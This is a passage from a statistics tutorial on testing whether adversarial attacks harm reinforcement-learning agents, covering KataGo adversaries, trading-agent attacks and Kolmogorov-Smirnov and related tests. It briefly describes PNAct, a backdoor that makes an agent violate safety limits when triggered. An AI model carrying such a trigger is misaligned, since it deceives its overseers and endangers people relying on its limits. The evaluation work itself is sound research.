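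The table applies the method to other results from Wang and colleagues. The last three rows concern a later KataGo network whose developer had added examples of the attack to its training.

| KataGo version and search per move | Adversary's wins | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no search | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 2022, 4,096 positions | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% | 94.3–96.9% |
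| 2022, 10 million positions | 36 of 50 | 72% | 58–84% |
| 2023, 32 positions, original adversary | 0 of 50 | 0% | 0–7% |
| 2023, 4,096 positions, retrained adversary | 188 of 400 | 47% | 42–52% |
| 2023, 100,000 positions, retrained adversary | 7 of 40 | 17.5% | 7–33% |

More search clearly helped the 2022 network, since the intervals for 4,096 and 10 million positions do not overlap. Wang and colleagues also report 82% of 50 games at 1 million positions. That is 10 points above the 72% result, but the interval for the difference is about −6 to 26, so those two results alone do not show that the extra search helped.

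These win rates count as evidence of an attack because the adversary plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. An opponent that beat KataGo by playing better Go would also have a high win rate, but Wang and colleagues would hesitate to call that an attack.

Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries against later versions of KataGo. One won 91% of its games against a December 2023 network. KataGo's developer then added positions from that adversary's games to the training data, and the same adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network, which puts the upper confidence limit on its win rate at 1.8%. Another adversary, trained against the May 2024 network, won 75% of its games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move and 56% when it searched 65,536. A low win rate for one attacker, however precisely measured, therefore does not limit how often another attacker can win.

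Estimating a win rate near 50% precisely takes many games. A 56% win rate has a 95% confidence interval of 41% to 70% if it comes from 28 wins in 50 games, and 51% to 61% if it comes from 224 wins in 400. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), a study of agents for the card game Legends of Code and Magic, found that 1,000 games fixed a win rate only to within 3 percentage points. Its researchers chose the number of games in advance. Testers who instead check the result as they go and stop once the interval excludes 50% will find differences between equal players far more than 5% of the time.

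The binomial interval assumes that games are independent. If both players always choose their preferred move and every game starts from the same position, all 50 games will be identical, so the tester has to vary the starting positions.

Win rates also don't measure the margin of victory. If a Pong agent wins 21–5 without an attacker and 21–19 with one, its return falls by 14 points but its win rate doesn't change. Wang and colleagues tracked both the win rate and the score difference, although their attack did not optimise for the latter.

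### Setting a threshold before the runs

The same drop in reward can be minor in one task and severe in another. Mohan and colleagues report the best average training reward of six agents, which ranges from 19.1 for an agent in a highway driving simulator to 286.0 for one that lands a simulated spacecraft. Losing 14.4 points would remove three quarters of the first agent's reward and 5% of the second's. Dividing the loss by the natural return in this way is common, but it also has problems, particularly where scores can be negative.

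The agent must also earn reward that an attack can reduce. One of the spacecraft agents in the same study scored only 122.5, and it did better under all three attacks than without them. The area under its curve of return against ε, divided by its unattacked value, was between 1.28 and 1.47. Mohan and colleagues attribute this to a weak agent that small perturbations happened to help, and they warn against reading it as robustness. One driving agent scored exactly 1.000 under every attack, with and without every defence. It may have acted the same way whatever it observed, in which case altering its observations could not have lowered its score.

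In two-player games with equal sides, a 50% win rate is a natural threshold for a successful attack. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a new agent against a fixed policy in a fighting game and uses the new agent's win rate to measure how exploitable that policy is. The new agent won more than half its games against every policy tested, so none was close to a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But an adversary that wins 45% of the time may still be a serious problem if the victim normally wins every game against opponents of that strength.

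The tester should choose the score, the threshold, the summary statistic and the number of episodes before running the attack. Under one suitable rule, the attack succeeds if the whole 95% interval for the mean drop lies above 10 points, fails if the whole interval lies below 10, and is undecided otherwise. The tester can base the 10-point threshold on the gap between the victim's score and a random agent's, or on the score at which the task counts as failed.

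On the invented data this rule gives no verdict, because the interval runs from −1.0 to 29.8. A tester who required only a mean drop above 10 would report success, as would one who required the mean of the worst two episodes to be below 60. A tester who required a median drop above 10 would report failure. Anyone who chooses among these rules after seeing the returns can therefore choose the verdict.

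When a tester tries several attacks on one victim, each confidence interval has to be wider. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. With six attacks, each interval would have to be a 99.2% interval to keep the error rate for the whole set at 5%.

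## Testing whether the two reward distributions differ: the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

For the ten natural and ten attacked episodes, the verdict depended on whether the tester summarised the returns by their mean, median or worst cases. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test avoids that choice by comparing the two sets of returns at every level of reward. A tester can use it to decide whether the attacker changed the distribution of returns at all, but it doesn't measure how much reward the victim lost.

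### The largest gap between two curves

The *cumulative distribution* of a sample gives, for any return x, the share of episodes that returned x or less. With n episodes, it is

F(x) = (number of returns ≤ x) / n

The curve starts at 0, rises by 1/n at each observed return and ends at 1. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance D is the largest vertical gap between the attacked curve F_A and the natural curve F_N:

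D = max over x of |F_A(x) − F_N(x)|

The gap can change only at an observed return, so the tester needs to check only those values. The table shows the gap at selected points in the invented data.

| Return x | Attacked episodes at or below x | Natural episodes at or below x | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.2 |
| 90 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.4 |
| 92 | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.3 |
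| 94 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.5 |
| 98 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.5 |
| 101 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.2 |
| 105 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.2 |
| 108 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 |

The largest gap is 0.5, so D = 0.5. The gap reaches this size at a return of 94, for example, where 60% of the attacked episodes had returns of 94 or less, compared with 10% of the natural ones. If every episode ends in a win or a loss, D is the difference between the two win rates. For the simulated runner that Gleave and colleagues attacked, D was 0.39.

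Viehmann (2021) points out in *Numerically more stable computation of the p-values for the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* that the test uses only the ranks of the observations. It therefore needs no assumption about the shape of the distributions, but it also does not measure how far apart the returns are. If the two ruined episodes had returned 86 and 87 instead of 40 and 55, the mean drop would shrink from 14.4 points to 6.6. If they had each returned −1,000, the drop would be 223.9. D is 0.5 in all three cases.

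### The null hypothesis and the exact p-value

Two samples from the same distribution almost never have identical curves, so some gap between them is normal. The *null hypothesis* is that the attack did not change the distribution of returns. The p-value is the probability of a D at least as large as the observed one if that hypothesis is true. By convention, a tester rejects the hypothesis when p is below 0.05.

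With equal numbers of episodes, the tester can find the p-value by counting. They sort all 20 returns from lowest to highest and trace a path that goes up one step for each attacked return and down one step for each natural return. The path starts and ends at zero because it has ten steps each way. Its height after each return, divided by ten, is the gap between the two curves at that return. A D of 0.5 or more means that the path reaches +5 or −5.

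If the attacker has no effect, the labels "attacked" and "natural" are interchangeable. Cui, Li and Liu (2025) explain in *Crossing the Kolmogorov–Smirnov Boundary* that every ordering of the 20 returns is then equally likely. There are C(20, 10) = 184,756 orderings, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The p-value is the share of orderings whose paths touch +5 or −5.

To count the paths that touch +5, take each one and reverse every step after its first touch. The altered path ends at +10 instead of 0, so it has 15 steps up and 5 down. Each original path matches exactly one altered path, so C(20, 5) = 15,504 paths touch +5, and by symmetry the same number touch −5. Adding the two counts gives 31,008. But two paths touch both levels (five steps up, ten down, five up, and its mirror image), and the sum includes each of them twice. Subtracting the duplicates leaves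 31,006, and

p = 31,006 / 184,756 = 0.168

Wei and Dudley (2011), in *Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case*, credit the general formula to Gnedenko and Korolyuk, who published it in 1952. For n episodes of each kind and k = nD,

p = 2 × [C(2n, n − k) − C(2n, n − 2k) + C(2n, n − 3k) − …] / C(2n, n)

The sum stops when n − jk would become negative. On the invented data it has two terms, 15,504 and 1.

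About one experiment in six would produce a gap at least this large even with a harmless attacker, so the tester cannot reject the null hypothesis. This doesn't show that the attacker is harmless, and Welch's interval for the mean drop was also inconclusive. With ten episodes per side, D = 0.6 gives p = 0.052, so D must be at least 0.7 for p to fall below 0.05. With three episodes per side, even complete separation gives p = 0.1, so the test cannot reject at the 5% level. Wei and Dudley give four as the smallest equal sample size at which it can.

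### Large samples, unequal samples and ties

For large samples there is a shortcut. If λ = D × √(n/2), the p-value approaches

2 × (e^(−2λ²) − e^(−8λ²) + e^(−18λ²) − …)

This equals 0.05 at λ = 1.358, so D is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds the critical value

1.358 × √(2/n)

| Episodes of each kind | Critical value from the formula | Smallest D with an exact p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
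| 10 | 0.607 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 0.272 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.192 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.061 |

The last column is slightly higher in the first three rows because D can only be a multiple of 1/n.

The first term alone, 2e^(−nD²), is accurate enough for a quick check. On the invented data it gives 0.164 instead of 0.168. Wei and Dudley proved that this expression is never below the true p-value when both samples have at least 458 observations. For equal samples of 4 to 457 observations each, they found that the true p-value could exceed it by up to about 8%, which matters only for a result close to the threshold.

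When the numbers of natural and attacked episodes, n and m, differ, the critical value is 1.358 × √((n + m)/(nm)). With 50 attacked episodes, raising the number of natural episodes from 50 to 120 lowers the critical value from 0.272 to 0.229. Unequal sample sizes also require a slightly different count for the exact p-value. Cui and colleagues represent each ordering as a path on a grid and count, point by point, the paths on which the gap stays below D. For samples of 100 and 80 and a D of 0.12, this gives an exact p-value of 0.506, while the large-sample series gives 0.544.

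All these formulas assume that no two returns are equal, but Pong returns are whole numbers, so ties are common. The tester should count every episode tied at a given return before measuring the gap there, or D will depend on the order in which the software lists them. Even with ties counted this way, the standard p-value tends to be too high. A permutation test corrects this by shuffling the labels "attacked" and "natural" thousands of times and recomputing D each time. The p-value is then the share of shuffles in which D is at least as large as the observed value.

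The test can also compare one sample with a theoretical curve. A tester might do this to check that returns are roughly normal before relying on Welch's method, but the usual critical value is wrong if the tester fitted the curve to the same data. Cui and colleagues drew 2,000 samples of 100 values from a normal distribution and compared each with a normal curve fitted to it. The test rejected none of them, when a correctly calibrated test would have rejected about 5%. A test this lenient will also fail to reject many samples that are not normal. When the researchers found the cutoff by refitting the curve to simulated samples, the test rejected 4.4%.

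Large samples cause the opposite problem. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing (2024)*, which studies how much trained networks vary from run to run, warns that the test then often rejects the null hypothesis over small changes. For the half-point drop in Pong, with normally distributed returns and a standard deviation of 5, the largest gap between the two true curves is only 0.04, but the critical value is also 0.04 with about 2,300 episodes of each kind.

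### An adversary in a simulated stock market

*Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents* (2023) used the test to judge an attack on automated stock traders. The adversary had no access to the victim's network and could influence the victim only by trading in the same market.

The researchers ran the attack in ABIDES, a simulator in which many software traders send orders to an artificial exchange. Such an attack needs a simulator like this because prices in a replay of historical data would not respond to the adversary's orders. The three victims were a baseline agent, an ensemble method, and trading software from the researchers' industrial partner. The researchers tested each victim for 50 episodes in each of three market configurations.

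For each episode they calculated the mean reward per step. If all episodes have the same length, using the return would give the same D, because dividing every return by the same number doesn't change their order. The null hypothesis was that the rewards with and without the adversary came from the same distribution. The study reports one test for each victim, with D values of 0.72, 0.64 and 0.54 and p-values from about 10⁻¹² to 5 × 10⁻⁷.

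The published p-values can be used to check how many episodes went into each test, and they match the exact formula with 50 episodes of each kind.

| Reported D | k = 50D | Exact p, 50 against 50 | Large-sample p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 36 | 8.8 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.64 | 32 | 6.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.54 | 27 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ |

Three market configurations of 50 episodes each would give 150 episodes per victim. If the researchers had pooled them all, a D of 0.72 would have produced a p-value near 10⁻³⁷, so each test compares 50 values with 50. The researchers do not explain how they got one set of 50 from three configurations. They may have tested a single configuration, or averaged each group of three matching episodes into one value.

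Averaging three independent episodes reduces the spread of the rewards by a factor of √3 but leaves the difference between the means unchanged, so the two curves move further apart and D increases. If rewards are normal with equal spread, and the attack shifts them equally in every configuration, a D of 0.72 between averages corresponds to a D of about 0.47 between single episodes. The p-values would still be valid for the averages, but D would overstate how well the reward from a single episode distinguishes attacked from natural runs.

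The natural and attacked episodes also appear to be paired, since the study ran both versions of the same simulation in parallel, but the standard test assumes independent samples. If the attacked and unattacked traders tend to do well on the same days, the two distribution curves rise and fall together, and chance gaps between them are smaller than the test assumes. The published p-values are then too high, so such pairing would strengthen the study's conclusion.

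The test gives very strong evidence that the rewards differ for all three victims. A D of 0.72 means that, at some reward level, the share of attacked episodes below that level differs from the share of natural episodes below it by 72 percentage points. The test does not measure how much the victims lost. The study reports those losses separately, as percentages, and also measures changes in the victims' policy output. A significant D also does not show that the adversary's strategy caused the loss, because any additional trader moves prices. A control run with an ordinary trader placing similar orders would separate the effect of the strategy from the effect of adding a trader.

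The result also doesn't show that the attack would work on a retrained victim, because the unit of replication in each test is the episode, not the training run. In experiments on simulated robots, *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* compared the strongest 5% of attacker configurations against each of several defences and found little overlap. This gives some reason for caution, but it is only indirect evidence, because those defences differ more than two training runs of one agent do.

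### Earlier uses in comparing algorithms

Well before the trading study, *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2014) applied the test to learning agents at the 5% level, alongside bootstrap comparisons of summary statistics, because two distributions can have the same mean and still differ. The paper mistakenly calls two distributions significantly different if D exceeds the significance level, 0.05. The p-value should be compared with 0.05, or D with its critical value. A D of 0.05 is significant at the 5% level only with about 1,475 or more observations in each sample.

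Henderson and colleagues included the test in 2017 among several ways to check whether one algorithm really outperforms another. They compared four algorithms on four simulated robots, with five training runs per algorithm. On Walker2d, for example, ACKTR scored slightly higher than DDPG, but the difference was not significant under either the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test (D = 0.40, p = 0.697) or a t-test.

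Their p-values, which they calculated with the Python library SciPy, are too low. They match a large-sample approximation that replaces √(n/2) with √(n/2) + 0.12 + 0.11/√(n/2), and five runs are too few for it. The exact formula gives these values:

| D with five runs a side | Printed p | Exact p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.697 | 0.873 |
| 0.60 | 0.209 | 0.357 |
| 0.80 | 0.036 | 0.079 |
| 1.00 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

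The error changes some conclusions. Of the 24 comparisons, 13 have a printed p-value below 0.05, but seven of those have a D of 0.80 and are not significant by the exact calculation. A tester who takes a p-value from a software library should therefore report whether it is exact or approximate.

Two later papers by one group advised against the test for a different reason. *How Many Random Seeds?* says that the test cannot show which of two algorithms is better. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* adds that the test checks whether two distributions are equal, while researchers usually want to compare means or medians. Two algorithms with the same average score but different spreads could produce a significant D.

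The objection is weaker for attacks, where a change in the spread of returns can itself be the damage. An attack that ruins some episodes and slightly improves others might leave the mean unchanged. The tester still needs to know the direction of the change, and can either report the mean drop beside D or use the one-sided version of the test, which measures only how far the attacked curve rises above the natural one. The one-sided p-value for samples of equal size is C(2n, n − k)/C(2n, n), or 0.084 on the invented data. The tester must choose the one-sided test before seeing the returns, because switching to it afterwards roughly halves the p-value without any new evidence.

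*Statistical Context Detection for Deep Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a one-sided test on a related problem, detecting when an agent that learns many tasks in succession has met a new one. For two samples of equal size n at the 5% level, its threshold is 1.358 × √(2/n), the same as for the two-sided test. With this threshold, a one-sided test has a false-alarm rate of about 2.5% in large samples, so it is stricter than the 5% level implies.

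### Attack studies in 2025 and 2026

More recent attack studies compare rewards in other ways. *PNAct* (2025) plants a backdoor in an agent that makes it break its safety limits when a trigger appears but behave normally otherwise. The study plotted total reward and total cost over 1,000 rounds with the trigger and 1,000 without it, and the researchers judged the difference by eye. Cost is mostly below the limit without the trigger and mostly above it with the trigger. With so many rounds, any D above 0.061 would have been significant, so a test would have added little when the difference was this visible. Reward was slightly higher with the trigger, so a two-sided test on reward alone might have detected an effect without showing that the agent broke its safety limits.

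*Execution Is the New Attack Surface* (2026) studies attacks on cryptocurrency trading agents and compares an agent with and without a protective layer. Its data are per-step profits and losses, which are correlated over time. Tests that treat each step as independent, including the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, would overstate the evidence. The study instead uses a block bootstrap, which resamples stretches of consecutive steps to preserve the correlation within each stretch. In units of 10⁻⁵, the 95% interval for the mean financial return per step was −9.85 to −5.01 without the protection and −2.27 to −1.71 with it.

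The researchers also compared matching steps with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences within pairs, and obtained p = 0.0113. This test accounts for the pairing but assumes that the differences are independent from one step to the next, so the bootstrap intervals are more reliable. The 2023 trading study avoided the problem of dependence between steps by reducing each episode to one number.

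*PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark for policies that control real robots, uses a Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic to compare policies, not attacks. It averages the statistic over several conditions and finds p-values by resampling whole episodes. Because this procedure is not standard, the researchers tested how often it gives false positives. They randomly split one policy's episodes into two halves, so that any difference was due to chance, and ran the full test on the halves. They did the same with 396 episodes in which a human operated the robot remotely, and ran 500 trials of each check.

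A tester can apply the same check to natural episodes before attacking the agent. A sound test at the 5% level should reject in about 25 or fewer of 500 random splits, give or take 5. With the approximate p-values that Henderson and colleagues used, splitting ten runs of one algorithm into two groups of five would produce a "significant" difference in 7.9% of splits, or about 40 out of 500.

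## What the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test misses when episodes are few

A test can have a false positive rate below 5% and still miss most real attacks. Its *power* is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size with a given number of episodes. With ten or twenty attacked episodes and as many unattacked ones, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test has little power, even against attacks that do serious damage.

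### The gap a small sample needs

With n natural and n attacked episodes, the most extreme result is complete separation, where the attacked returns are all lower or all higher than the natural ones. Only 2 of the C(2n, n) orderings are completely separated, so the p-value cannot fall below 2/C(2n, n).

| Episodes of each kind | Smallest possible p | Smallest D with p below 0.05 | p at that D |
|---|---|---|---|
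| 3 | 0.1 | none | – |
| 4 | 0.029 | 1.0 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 1.0 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.70 | 0.012 |
| 20 | below 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.45 | 0.034 |
| 50 | below 10⁻²⁸ | 0.28 | 0.039 |

In the invented data, a D of 0.5 gave p = 0.168 with ten episodes of each kind. The same D would give p = 0.012 with twenty of each kind and about 5 × 10⁻⁶ with fifty.

The last column also gives the test's actual false-positive rate, which is below 5% because D moves in steps of 1/n. With ten episodes, a test set at the 5% level has a false-positive rate of only 1.2%, and this extra strictness makes it miss more attacks.

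Because D changes in steps, the probability of a gap of at least D differs from the probability of a gap greater than D, according to the documentation of Hipparchus, a Java mathematics library. Its two-sample tests have a setting that chooses between them. For D = 0.6 with ten episodes, "at least" gives 0.052 and "greater than" gives 0.012, so the setting decides whether the result is significant at the 0.05 level. The usual p-value includes the observed gap, so it matches "at least".

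### Attacks that ruin a few episodes

Suppose an attack ruins one episode in five, pushing its return below anything the victim normally gets, and leaves the other episodes unchanged. The true D is 0.2. The path-counting method for the exact p-value also gives the probability that the test notices. If K attacked episodes are ruined, the path starts with K steps up. Its probability of later reaching the rejection height k, when K is less than k, is

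C(2n − K, n − k) / C(2n − K, n)

Averaging this over the possible values of K gives the power in the table. The last column shows a simpler alternative, in which the tester defines a ruined episode before the runs, say as a return below 60, and compares the number of ruined episodes with and without the attacker using Fisher's exact test. This test calculates how often chance alone would split the ruined episodes at least this unevenly. The figures assume that the victim never ruins an episode without the attacker.

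| Episodes of each kind | Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detects the attack | Count of ruined episodes detects it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 3% |
| 20 | 12% | 37% |
| 50 | 38% | 95% |
| 100 | 78% | almost 100% |

With ten episodes, neither counting ruined episodes nor the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test works. With fifty, counting detects the attack if six attacked episodes and no natural ones are ruined (p = 0.027), but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test still misses it in most experiments.

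Rarer failures are harder to detect. An attack that ruins 5% of episodes moves D by about 0.05, and the critical value falls to 0.05 only with about 1,475 attacked and 1,475 unattacked episodes. A test that compares the number of ruined episodes reaches 80% power with about 157 of each. With ten attacked episodes, the attack ruins none of them in 60% of experiments, and then no test could find the damage.

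The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can miss a change in the lowest returns because it applies one critical value at every level of reward. If a share F of returns normally falls below some level, the gap between the shares with and without the attack varies by chance with a standard deviation of about √(2F(1 − F)/n), where n is the number of episodes of each kind. With n = 100, this is 0.071 at the median but only 0.031 at the level that 5% of returns fall below. A gap of 0.15 is about two standard deviations at the median and nearly five in the lower tail, but it is not significant in either place because the critical value is 0.20.

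Failing to reject is therefore not evidence that the attack failed. To claim that an attack did little, the tester needs an upper limit on the damage. Welch's interval for the invented data ran from −1.0 to 29.8 points, so the attack may have reduced the victim's natural return by nearly 30%.

### Rejections that do not mean damage

The two-sided test can also reject when an attack helped the victim or changed only the spread of its returns. If natural returns are normal with a standard deviation of 5 and the attack doubles that without changing the mean, the true D is 0.16, which equals the critical value at about 140 episodes with the attack and 140 without.

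The Python library SciPy calls the test's one-sided versions "less" and "greater". The names refer to the cumulative curves, and a higher curve means lower returns. A tester who enters the attacked returns first therefore needs "greater" to detect a loss.

SciPy's documentation also states that the test expects independent samples from continuous distributions. Repeated scores break the second condition. For example, if a victim wins 9 of 10 games unattacked and 3 of 10 under attack, D is 0.6 and the standard p-value is 0.052. Shuffling the labels gives the correct p-value, 0.020. According to RDocumentation, the R function *KS2sample* calculates p-values for samples with repeated values and accepts a weight function, which a tester could use to make differences in the tails count for more.

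Dependence between episodes is more dangerous, because it makes the p-value too low. Suppose the victim and the game are deterministic and the tester plays each of the ten starting positions five times instead of once. The test then has fifty natural and fifty attacked returns, but these are the original ten of each repeated five times. D is still 0.5, but the p-value drops from 0.168 to 5 × 10⁻⁶ even though the repeats add no information.

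### Other tests on the same returns

Several other tests apply to the same ten natural and ten attacked returns.

| Method | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | Largest gap between the two curves | D = 0.5, p = 0.168 |
| Welch's test | Means, relative to their standard error | Drop of 14.4, p = 0.064 |
| Mann-Whitney test | Order of the returns | Attacked lower in 79 of 100 pairs, p = 0.029 |
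| Permutation test | Means, after shuffling the labels | Drop of 14.4, p about 0.02 |
| Wasserstein distance | Average distance between the sorted returns | 14.4 points |

The Mann-Whitney test pairs every attacked return with every natural one and counts how often the attacked return is lower. A harmless attack would average 50 out of 100 pairs. Here the count is 79, and only 5,322 of the 184,756 possible orderings (2.9%) are at least that lopsided in either direction. Every attacked return is lower than the natural return of the same rank, and the Mann-Whitney test adds up these small differences, whereas the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses only the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.

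The permutation test in the table recalculates the difference in means, instead of D, after each shuffle. A difference of 14.4 can arise only if the two ruined episodes, with returns of 40 and 55, land in the same group, which happens in 47% of shuffles. The other eight returns in that group must also be low, which happens in about 4% of those cases.

The Wasserstein distance is the mean of the gaps between returns of equal rank: 92 and 40, 95 and 55, and so on up to 108 and 105. Unlike D, it is in units of reward. Here it equals the mean drop because every gap has the same sign. If the attacked returns were higher at some ranks and lower at others, the distance would be larger than the mean drop. The tester can get a p-value for it by shuffling the attacked and unattacked labels.

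Changing the two lowest attacked returns leaves D at 0.5, but the other tests do not all respond in the same way.

| Two lowest attacked returns | Mean drop | Kolmogorov-Smirnov p | Mann-Whitney p | Welch p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 and 87 | 6.6 | 0.168 | 0.029 | 0.020 |
| 40 and 55 | 14.4 | 0.168 | 0.029 | 0.064 |
| −1,000 and −1,000 | 223.9 | 0.168 | 0.029 | 0.16 |

The Mann-Whitney test also uses only the order of the returns, so its p-value stays the same. Welch's p-value rises as the attack gets worse, because the collapses increase the estimated spread faster than they increase the mean drop. Two collapses in ten episodes leave the true mean very uncertain. A tester who relied on Welch's test alone would report the mild attack as a success and the catastrophic one as inconclusive.

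As with the summary statistic, the tester has to choose the test before seeing the returns. Running all four and reporting the lowest p-value raises the false-positive rate above 5%. The rate would be 19% if the tests were independent, but it is lower here because they share the same data. A tester who wants to use several tests can treat the lowest of their p-values as a single statistic and find its distribution by shuffling the labels.

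### Paired runs

None of these tests uses pairing. When each attacked episode shares a seed with a natural one, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test is a rank-based test that does. The tester subtracts the returns within each pair, ranks the differences by absolute size, and adds up the ranks of the pairs in which the attack raised the return. If the attack has no effect, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so all 2ⁿ sign patterns for n pairs are equally likely.

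Suppose the attack lowers the return in nine pairs out of ten, and the one increase is the third-smallest change. The rank sum for the increases is 3. Of the 1,024 sign patterns, 5 have a sum of 3 or less, and reversing their signs gives 5 more that are equally extreme, so the two-sided p-value is 10/1,024, or about 0.01.

Pairing matters a lot for the five Pong pairs, which have drops of 2, 3, 2, 2 and 3 points. If the tester ignores the pairs, D is 0.4 and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov p-value is about 0.87. The signed-rank test gives a p-value of 2/32 = 0.0625, the lowest possible with five pairs, so the tester needs at least six pairs to reach the 5% level. A paired t-test gives 0.0006, but it assumes that the differences are roughly normal, and five pairs are too few to confirm that.

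### Simulated error rates and power

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* measured the error rates of six tests, not including the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, by applying them to data for which the right answer was known. The researchers drew samples from normal, skewed (log-normal) and two-peaked distributions, and from 192 real training runs each of two learning algorithms, SAC and TD3. They gave both samples the same centre to measure false positives, and shifted one of them to measure power.

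The bootstrap produced far too many false positives unless samples were larger than about 40. The paper advises against using it with sample sizes below 50, and against the permutation test with sample sizes below 10. Welch's test was among the most robust, but its false-positive rate was around 10%, even in large samples, when it compared a skewed distribution with a normal one of smaller spread. The paper therefore suggests a stricter threshold, such as 0.01, when returns may not be normal. An attack that occasionally ruins an episode skews returns in this way.

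The Mann-Whitney test assumes that the two distributions have the same shape and spread. When one was skewed and the other symmetric, its false-positive rate was high and rose with the sample size. If an attack changes the shape of the return distribution, a low p-value is evidence that returns with and without the attack rank differently, but it does not prove that the median fell.

For two normal distributions one standard deviation apart, Welch's test detected the difference in 27% of simulated experiments with 5 runs per group, 55% with 10, 86% with 20 and 97% with 30. The largest gap between their cumulative distributions, D, is 0.38, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs an observed gap of at least 0.7 with 10 runs per group, or 0.45 with 20, to detect a difference.

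The power of the Mann-Whitney test depends heavily on the shape of the data. These figures are for 20 runs in each group and a gap of one standard deviation, measured between means for Welch's test and between medians for Mann-Whitney.

| Distributions compared | Welch's test | Mann-Whitney test |
|---|---|---|
| Two normal, equal spread | 86% | 86% |
| Two skewed, equal spread | 86% | 98% |
| Normal and two-peaked with twice the spread | 86% | 53% |
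| Skewed and two-peaked with twice the spread | 85% | 30% |

An attack that ruins some episodes is most like the third row, although the simulated peaks were equal in size, whereas ruined episodes are usually a minority. This resemblance is a reason to prefer Welch's test for such attacks, even though Mann-Whitney gave the lower p-value on the invented data.

The paper's comparison of SAC and TD3 found a gap between means of 0.93 standard deviations, which happens to match the invented data. The paper concludes that tests of means need 10 to 15 runs for 80% power and tests of medians need 15 to 20. The table behind this conclusion appears to have its columns in the wrong order. It shows zero power for the ordinary t-test with three runs, but in the paper's other tables only Mann-Whitney has zero power with so few runs. If the order is corrected, the rank-based tests need 10 to 15 runs and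 the t-tests need 15 to 20.

*How Many Random Seeds?*, by the same group, shows how easily a small sample can mislead. The two algorithms that Welch's test and the bootstrap both separated with five seeds each were the same algorithm running the same code. To find out how often this happens, the researchers repeatedly split 42 runs of one algorithm at random into two groups and tested each split. With five runs per group, the bootstrap found a difference in about 10% of the splits, and Welch's test in slightly more than 5%.

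### Using the rewards within an episode

All the tests so far reduce an episode to one number, but a victim that plays for 1,000 steps produces 1,000 rewards. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2020) introduces a test that uses these individual rewards. The test is meant to detect when a trained agent's performance drops because its surroundings have changed, for example through wear in a robot. The paper does not study attacks, but the statistical problem is the same, which is to decide whether a fixed policy's rewards have fallen.

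Rewards at neighbouring steps are correlated, and some steps are much noisier than others. Greenberg and Mannor first record many unattacked episodes of fixed length T and estimate the covariance matrix Σ, which contains the variance of the reward at each step and its covariance with the reward at every other step. They then replace the plain sum of rewards by a weighted sum

s = 1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ X

where X is the list of rewards and 1 is a list of ones. Noisy steps get small weights. If s falls below a threshold, the test reports a deterioration. To set the threshold, they resample whole episodes from the record, which preserves the correlations within each episode.

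An episode might have two independent halves, with reward standard deviations of 1 and 10, and an attack might remove 1 point from each. The plain return has a standard deviation of about 10 and falls by 2 points, which is a fifth of a standard deviation. Weighting each half by the inverse of its variance gives weights of 1 and 0.01. The weighted sum has a standard deviation of about 1 and falls by 1.01, which is about a full standard deviation. The number of episodes needed is inversely proportional to the square of this ratio, so the weighted test needs about 25 times fewer. Greenberg and Mannor prove that, with enough data and an equal loss at every step, the weighted sum is never less powerful than the plain one. If the rewards are also normally distributed, no other test is more powerful.

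The experiments tested the method on agents that balance a pendulum, run as a simulated cheetah and walk as a simulated humanoid. Each experiment changed the environment in a way that should hurt the agent, such as a larger penalty for using force, heavier bodies or stronger gravity, and ran 100 blocks of episodes per change. Every test was set to give false alarms in 5% of blocks. When the pendulum's force penalty rose to between 110% and 300% of its original value, a test on the plain mean reward did not detect the change, while the method's tests detected it every time, usually within a few episodes. Rewards at some steps of the pendulum task have variances up to 100,000 times larger than at others, and the noise from those steps hides the change in the plain mean.

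The cheetah's rewards get noisier as the episode goes on. In some scenarios the plain mean worked better on the first 100 steps of one episode than on ten full episodes, because the later steps added more noise than information.

The weighted test fails when an attack lowers most rewards but slightly raises the ones with large weights. This happened when Greenberg and Mannor lengthened the pendulum. When they shortened it, the test detected a deterioration even though the total reward had gone up. A significant result therefore shows that rewards changed at the low-noise steps, and the tester still has to report the drop in return separately. Running the weighted test alongside two standard ones, with the threshold adjusted for all three, gave reasonable results in every scenario.

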